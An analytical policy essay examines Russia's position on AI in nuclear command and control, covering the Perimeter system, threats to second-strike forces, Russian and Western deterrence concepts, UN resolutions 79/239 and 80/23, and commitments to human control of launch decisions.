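People who think Russia has already handed nuclear launch decisions to a machine are usually thinking of Perimeter, a Soviet system better known as Dead Hand. The Soviet Union deployed it within two years of the false alarm that Petrov caught in 1983, according to a book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Perimeter monitored for signs of a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it detected them and then could not reach the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to the lower-level official operating it. Stefanovich suggests viewing Perimeter and the "signal rockets", which broadcast launch orders in flight, as an additional channel for commanding the nuclear forces.

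In principle, such a backup gives a president less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because he knows that Russia can retaliate even if he dies.

Perimeter offers very little evidence about modern AI. A 1980s machine could check for signs of an attack and for a dead communications line by applying fixed rules, without learning from data. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, explains that nuclear-armed states have used rule-based techniques in these systems since the Cold War. These techniques work well when the inputs are predictable. She considers it unhelpful to compare them with today's deep learning, whose reasoning is opaque and whose errors are hard to foresee. Vasily Burenok, who heads a Russian Defence Ministry research institute, has likewise criticised a "fashionable tendency" in Russian writing to call even simple automation AI, according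 to a NATO Defense College review.

Perimeter also left the final step to a person. Stefanovich says it still does, but he thinks a fully automatic retaliatory strike is technically feasible and that handing authority to machines "may well return to the agenda" if strategic stability deteriorates rapidly. The analyst Samuel Bendett, quoted by Fox News, takes the system's survival as a sign that Moscow prefers semi-automatic systems to fully automatic ones. He may be right, but Moscow could also be keeping an old backup simply because it works.

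Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat to retaliate is easier to believe if the leader who made it cannot back down. A government that doubted its own survival might find this attractive, but it would also give up the chance to stop a mistake.

### Is the second strike in danger?

Some Western researchers share the Russian concern. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, warn that more autonomy in counterforce weapons may threaten second-strike forces. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, treat the risk to second-strike credibility as separate from the risks of AI in nuclear command. Both works, published by SIPRI, concern possible effects of AI and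 do not show that anyone can find and destroy Russia's hidden forces.

Karasev conceded in 2020 that there was no serious evidence that military AI would be as effective as expected. The technology has improved enormously since then, but a disarming strike requires more than better software. The attacker has to detect each launcher, distinguish it from decoys, track it and get a weapon there before it moves, and has to do this for almost all of them at once. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines at sea would have only about a 35 per cent chance of destroying all ten, and a single surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

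That calculation treats the ten attempts as independent. A breakthrough in sensing might expose all the submarines at once, and Russian planners who look ten or twenty years ahead will want to guard against it. They cannot easily check how close the United States is to such a breakthrough, because it would be secret.

Russia's confidence in its second-strike capability may affect how it uses AI. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that states lacking this confidence are more likely than others to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of "escalation at machine speed". He presents this as a tentative view from early in the age of AI. Stefanovich's remark about handing authority to machines rests on similar reasoning, which gives the argument some support from the Russian side.

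If Horowitz is right, American AI could make an accident more likely even if it endangers Russia's deterrent less than Moscow fears. Russian planners who expected their launchers to become visible would want faster warning and quicker orders, and would accept more automation to get them. Reassuring Moscow about its submarines and mobile missiles would therefore reduce the pressure to automate. Baklitskiy was not writing about AI, but his judgement that new weapons would have little effect while Russia could retaliate, and the other side believed it could, supports the same conclusion. Horowitz adds that Russia must also believe in its own ability to retaliate.

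Russia's capacity to automate its command system is a separate matter. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that Russia's military has written many technical standards and is moving to Astra Linux, a Russian-controlled operating system, to connect its command software. Institutional and methodological problems still limit system-wide integration. In 2025 the armed forces began systematically collecting data on drone operations and strike results to support AI for tactical use. Most of this concerns the war Russia is fighting, and it would be rash to infer from it what the much more secretive nuclear forces are doing.

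Kozyulin's slides give a more impressive picture, listing 236 petabytes of storage and a speed of 16 petaflops for Russia's National Defence Management Centre in Moscow, compared with 12 petabytes and 5 petaflops for its Pentagon counterpart. But storage does not make separate command systems work together, and 16 petaflops is little computing power by modern AI standards.

### Different ideas of deterrence

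In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina argues that Russian and Western ideas of deterrence differ, and that this is a problem for AI in nuclear decision-making. The discussion so far has assumed that these ideas are roughly the same. Zatsepina starts from the American theorist Kenneth Waltz, who wrote in 1988 that the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states approaches zero. In her account, new pressures such as strategic non-nuclear weapons threaten the stability that earlier deterrence theorists assumed.

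Some Russian writing supports her. Stefanovich reports that the Russian Foreign Ministry bases strategic stability on the ability to strike the enemy and assure retaliation. AI that helps Russian warheads get past missile defences therefore looks stabilising to Moscow, whereas an American planner may see a better first-strike weapon. Karasev points to a 2016 Russian–Chinese statement on "global strategic stability", which extends the term from nuclear forces to the general state of international security.

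The difference has limits, though. Karasev, Kozyulin and Baklitskiy all begin with the 1990 Soviet–American statement and its aim of removing incentives for a first strike. Kozyulin's distinction between crisis stability and arms race stability would be familiar to American students of the subject. The two countries may share a concept of strategic stability and still disagree about which weapons threaten that stability.

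If Zatsepina is right, more accurate sensors will not prevent every dangerous misreading. For example, Russia might move its mobile missiles out of their bases during a crisis to make them harder to hit. An American system trained on American assumptions might detect the movement accurately but classify it as preparation for an attack. Its operators would probably agree, because they share those assumptions. A Russian system could make the same mistake about American bombers. Testing each system against its own side's exercises would not reveal the error.

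Developers would need to test such systems against the other side's account of its own behaviour, which they can get only by talking to people who know that side. Shakirov suggests "fear-mapping", in which governments list the disasters they imagine AI could cause in nuclear command, analyse each one and look for ways to avoid it. Russian and American officials could do this without first agreeing on a theory of deterrence.

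## Russia's position on limits for AI in nuclear systems

Russia tells other governments that people make the decisions about its nuclear weapons. It also voted against the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, and its diplomats call limits on military AI premature. Russia can hold both positions as long as it decides for itself what human control means.

### Human control on Russia's terms

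In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI and asked governments for their views. In its undated reply, Russia calls human control over AI-enabled weapons an "important constraint". It wants a person to be able to intervene, change what the weapon is doing or switch it off. But it would also let an "upper-level control system" do this, and that system could be a machine.

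Russia leaves the form of control to each state and says control need not be direct. The methods it lists include reliable engineering, limits on targets and mission length, tests in realistic conditions, and supervision of the factory. A weapon that chose its own targets could satisfy much of this list without anyone watching it, but Russia holds the official who orders its use responsible for what happens.

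In its reply, Russia rejects the term "meaningful human control", which many governments and campaigners use for human involvement that goes beyond pressing a button. It also rejects "predictability" and "explainability". Russia argues that such terms have no general relation to law and politicise the discussion, and it sees no convincing reason for new bans.

In a working paper issued in June, the Russian Federation (2026) repeats most of this and gives more detail on where states should hold talks. Russia accepts multilateral talks if they work by consensus, which would give it a veto. It prefers the UN Disarmament Commission and the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons, and it opposes a new working group, partly because of the cost. It calls the international summits on "responsible" military AI "destructive". In its view, standards of responsibility would leave the leading countries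 free to act while holding back "undesirable" ones.

Neither document mentions nuclear weapons. Russia addressed them in its national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference, which the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes in machine translation. Russia states that it ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in the nuclear field, with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. The sentence describes existing practice rather than making a promise, and does not mention AI.

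Perimeter does not fit this description neatly, because it is meant for use when the highest leaders are dead or cannot be reached. Moscow could answer that those leaders approve its use in advance.

### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution that Mexico introduced on AI in nuclear command. Its main demand is that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming this and stating that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. States would report on these policies voluntarily. The resolution also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.

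Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and Mexico stressed that the text created no new process or mechanism. It passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. Six of the opponents have nuclear weapons: Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, lists the other three opponents as Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, lists the remaining nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, among the abstainers.

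Russia had explained its position on 30 October, before the vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that isolating the nuclear side of AI from strategic stability was "counterproductive". He wanted an integrated discussion, mainly among states with nuclear weapons, because the subject is extremely sensitive. He also called the initiative premature because states have no shared definition of AI or of human control, and said that any declaration without such definitions would be "speculative". Russia asked other delegations to join it in voting against the text.

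Yet Russia's NPT report contains such a declaration, and the passage about human judgment does not define its terms. Moscow is evidently willing to use vague language about its own practice, but it objects when other states write the language and might later hold Russia to it.

Russia's vote against the resolution is poor evidence that it wants machines to launch missiles, because Britain, France and the United States also voted against it after promising human control in 2022. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general because it feared a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. Acheson (2025) recounts in *Tech Won't Save Us* that in the October debate the United States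 insisted on national sovereignty over AI, while Russia argued that there was no convincing case for limiting any weapon that uses it.

### One missile warning under four texts

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Two years later Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision, not the steps before or after it, so it is narrower than Shanahan's paraphrase, which extends to carrying out a launch.

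The difference matters for early warning. Suppose a satellite detects a bright plume over the North Atlantic. An AI system compares it with past launches and, seconds later, reports a missile heading for the capital. Officers might check the satellite data before the warning reaches the leader, or the software might send the warning directly to the leader. In the extreme case, the software would order retaliation itself.

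| Text | Officers check, leader decides | No check, leader decides | Software orders the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Acceptable | Probably not | No |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Acceptable | Acceptable | No |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Acceptable | Unclear | No |
| Russia's NPT report, 2026 | Acceptable | Probably acceptable | No |

These are interpretations of short political sentences, and each government's lawyers could dispute them.

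Under the 2022 commitment, classifying the plume is surely an action critical to informing the decision, so a person has to take part in it. It is uncertain how much that person must do, and it might be enough for an officer to glance at the software's classification and forward it. In May 2026 the Trump administration kept the reference to "informing and executing" in its own NPT report and added that the commitment applied "in all cases", so the American position still covers earlier steps in the process than the sentence Biden agreed with Xi.

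Resolution 80/23 is harder to apply. Its demand for oversight seems to cover the classifier, since Su and colleagues count early-warning systems among the main areas for AI in NC3. But the text does not specify whether a person must check each warning or only supervise the system as a whole. The ban on autonomously initiating decisions is also ambiguous. If the alarm automatically summons the leadership to an emergency call, a critic could argue that the software has initiated a decision, while a defender would reply that it has only reported a missile.

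The Russian report requires human judgment to be decisive, and a leader who can reject the warning arguably meets that standard. If Russia applied its reply under resolution 79/239 to nuclear systems, the unchecked warning would be even easier to defend. The reply accepts testing and reliability as forms of control, and its list of ways to reduce risk includes prioritizing AI that gathers and processes information for military decisions.

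None of the four texts covers how readily the software raises an alarm. Su and colleagues distinguish false positives, where a system reports an attack that is not happening, from false negatives, where it misses a real one. If engineers make a system more sensitive without improving its sensors or software, it will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. A government that fears a surprise strike by stealthy conventional missiles has good reason to choose the more sensitive setting.

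This supports the Russian objection to treating AI separately, because a promise that the leader will decide whether to use nuclear weapons does not address the weapons that make Moscow want a warning system that is quick to raise an alarm. Russia's delegate did not make this argument. It also does not show that a separate rule would be useless, since requiring officers to check the data would catch some false alarms regardless of which missiles the United States deployed.

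### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Putin and Xi met on 19 November 2026, but the pledges reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) do not mention AI. The leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and made no arms control commitments. The other reported pledges concern UN reform, fuel supplies, non-proliferation and the immunity of state officials. Putin conceded that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said that nobody would have to comply with its decisions.

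The day after Trump and Xi discussed AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described was between the United States and China, and it concerned military decisions in general rather than nuclear ones.

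Trump's account is less clear. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm ran a headline in which he said "we" had agreed on AI controls at the Shenzhen summit. He could have meant himself and Xi, or all three leaders. Without a published text or Russian confirmation, there isn't enough evidence to say that Putin accepted a limit.

Even the US–Chinese agreement falls short of what arms control advocates wanted. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) had urged Trump and Xi to open high-level talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems, and proposed automated "firebreaks" to stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. He complained that the nuclear-weapon states had not held sustained discussions on how to apply the human control they all endorse.

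### Baklitskiy on AI limits

Baklitskiy does not appear to have taken a public position on AI limits in nuclear systems, on either resolution, or on Russia's votes. The closest he comes is the UNIDIR retreat report he wrote with Opatowski, which proposes further work on the "responsible" use of AI. Moscow dislikes that term, but the report summarises other people's discussion, so it is not evidence that he disagrees with Moscow.

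Baklitskiy's work on other weapons offers some hints, since he follows Schelling in expecting simple and conspicuous limits to last longest. A rule that a human must decide is simple but hardly conspicuous, because satellite images cannot show whether an officer checked a warning or merely forwarded it. He might disagree, but that would be a reason to doubt how much a declaration can achieve, not a reason to refuse one.

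### Does the strategic equation explain the refusal?

Baklitskiy's account of the strategic equation suggests that Moscow resists a separate AI rule because it would leave American missile defence and conventional weapons untouched. Russia's complaint about isolating AI from strategic stability fits this explanation well, as do the military analyst Igor Korotchenko's comments on the Shenzhen summit, made to Blinova in Russian state media. He worried about America's arsenal of precision weapons and the possibility that it would put such systems in space.

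But the delegate who explained Russia's vote did not mention missile defence or conventional weapons. In the same speech he opposed an expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament, again because it would work in isolation from negotiations on specific agreements. Russian diplomats habitually object to isolated measures, so we cannot tell from the phrase alone which American weapons, if any, Russia had in mind.

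Russia also opposes limits on AI where the nuclear balance is barely relevant, such as rules for drones that pick their own targets. American interceptors can hardly explain that opposition. Russia voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2024, as it had the year before, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). In the disarmament committee a year later, it was one of five states to oppose the general resolution on military AI, which 166 supported.

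Moscow does not always insist on settling all strategic issues together. Putin's offer to keep observing the New START limits for a year would have capped nuclear weapons without a new agreement on missile defence. Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, called the offer "important and timely" nine days before his delegation objected to treating AI in isolation. The offer depended on American restraint, so it was not wholly separate from the rest of the strategic balance. Still, Baklitskiy describes the equation as a general understanding that leads to several agreements, and one of those could cover AI.

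The strategic equation therefore helps to explain how Russia argues about nuclear AI, but it cannot account for the whole refusal.

Russia's stated objection to undefined terms has some merit, since Su and colleagues also find that states have yet to specify which actions must remain under human oversight. But its conditions for a definition are very hard to meet, which suggests that it is not in a hurry to solve the problem. It wants a definition that covers future systems, that scientists, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists all understand in the same way, and that nobody could construe as limiting technological progress.

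A wish to keep technical options open fits the pattern better. It would explain why Russia resists limits on both nuclear and conventional AI, wants control to include indirect methods, and warns against putting existing highly automated systems in a special category. The June 2026 paper describes speed as AI's main advantage, including in decision-making. ORF's analysts similarly think that the major nuclear-armed states voted against resolution 80/23 to avoid commitments that might constrain them later. But this explanation fits almost any refusal of any limit, and it does not show whether Russia has a particular system in mind.

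Russia may also have withheld a commitment on human control to use as a concession in wider talks after its invasion of Ukraine. Silicon UK's *US Urges No AI Control Of Nuclear Weapons* reported that an American official publicly urged Russia and China in May 2024 to match the Western commitment. Six months later China agreed with Biden on a sentence about human control, but Russia made no similar agreement. Bargaining might explain that difference. It explains the 2025 vote less well, because Washington opposed the same resolution and Russia gained no leverage over the United States by voting the same way.

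Baev (2025), in *Arms Control Putin-Style Goes Nowhere*, argues that AI and space technology are increasingly foreign to Russia's defence industry. He uses this to explain Putin's nuclear posturing and New START offer. He does not apply it to Russia's votes on AI, but it could help explain them too, since a country that is behind may fear rules that freeze its rivals' lead. Russia states almost exactly that fear in its working paper. Deputy Foreign Minister Ryabkov was more confident when asked at a Moscow conference about nuclear security in an era of AI competition. He said earlier work on deterrence would protect Russia "for decades to come", according to the radio station WDEZ. He was talking about the nuclear deterrent, so he could be right even if Baev is right about AI.

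A government that is behind in a technology may still favour limits on it. Russia is behind in missile defence and wants to restrict it. If Russia expected American AI to expose Russian submarines or mobile launchers, it might demand limits on those uses. The United States, which is well ahead in AI, voted the same way as Russia.

Washington could learn more by offering Moscow a bilateral statement on AI alone. The Biden–Xi wording would be a poor test because Russia has already said nearly as much in its NPT report. The 2022 wording would commit Russia to more because it covers the information that reaches the leader. If Russia refused this wording by itself but accepted it in a package with limits on interceptors or conventional missiles, that would strongly support the explanation drawn from Baklitskiy. If Russia signed as soon as relations with Washington improved, without any change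 in missile defence, bargaining would look more likely.

Moscow could show that definitions are the real obstacle by proposing its own definition of human control for nuclear systems and supporting a resolution that used it. Refusing to support such a resolution would suggest that it wants to keep its options open, especially if Russian procurement papers or exercises showed new automation in warning or command. The argument from technological weakness would gain support if Russia's position changed as its own AI improved, or if Russia proposed limits that constrained only the leading countries.

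The resolution put the subject back on the General Assembly's agenda for the session that began in September 2026. A vote there can show whether Russia's position has changed. Negotiating records would be better evidence of why, because diplomats can give the same public explanation for different private reasons.
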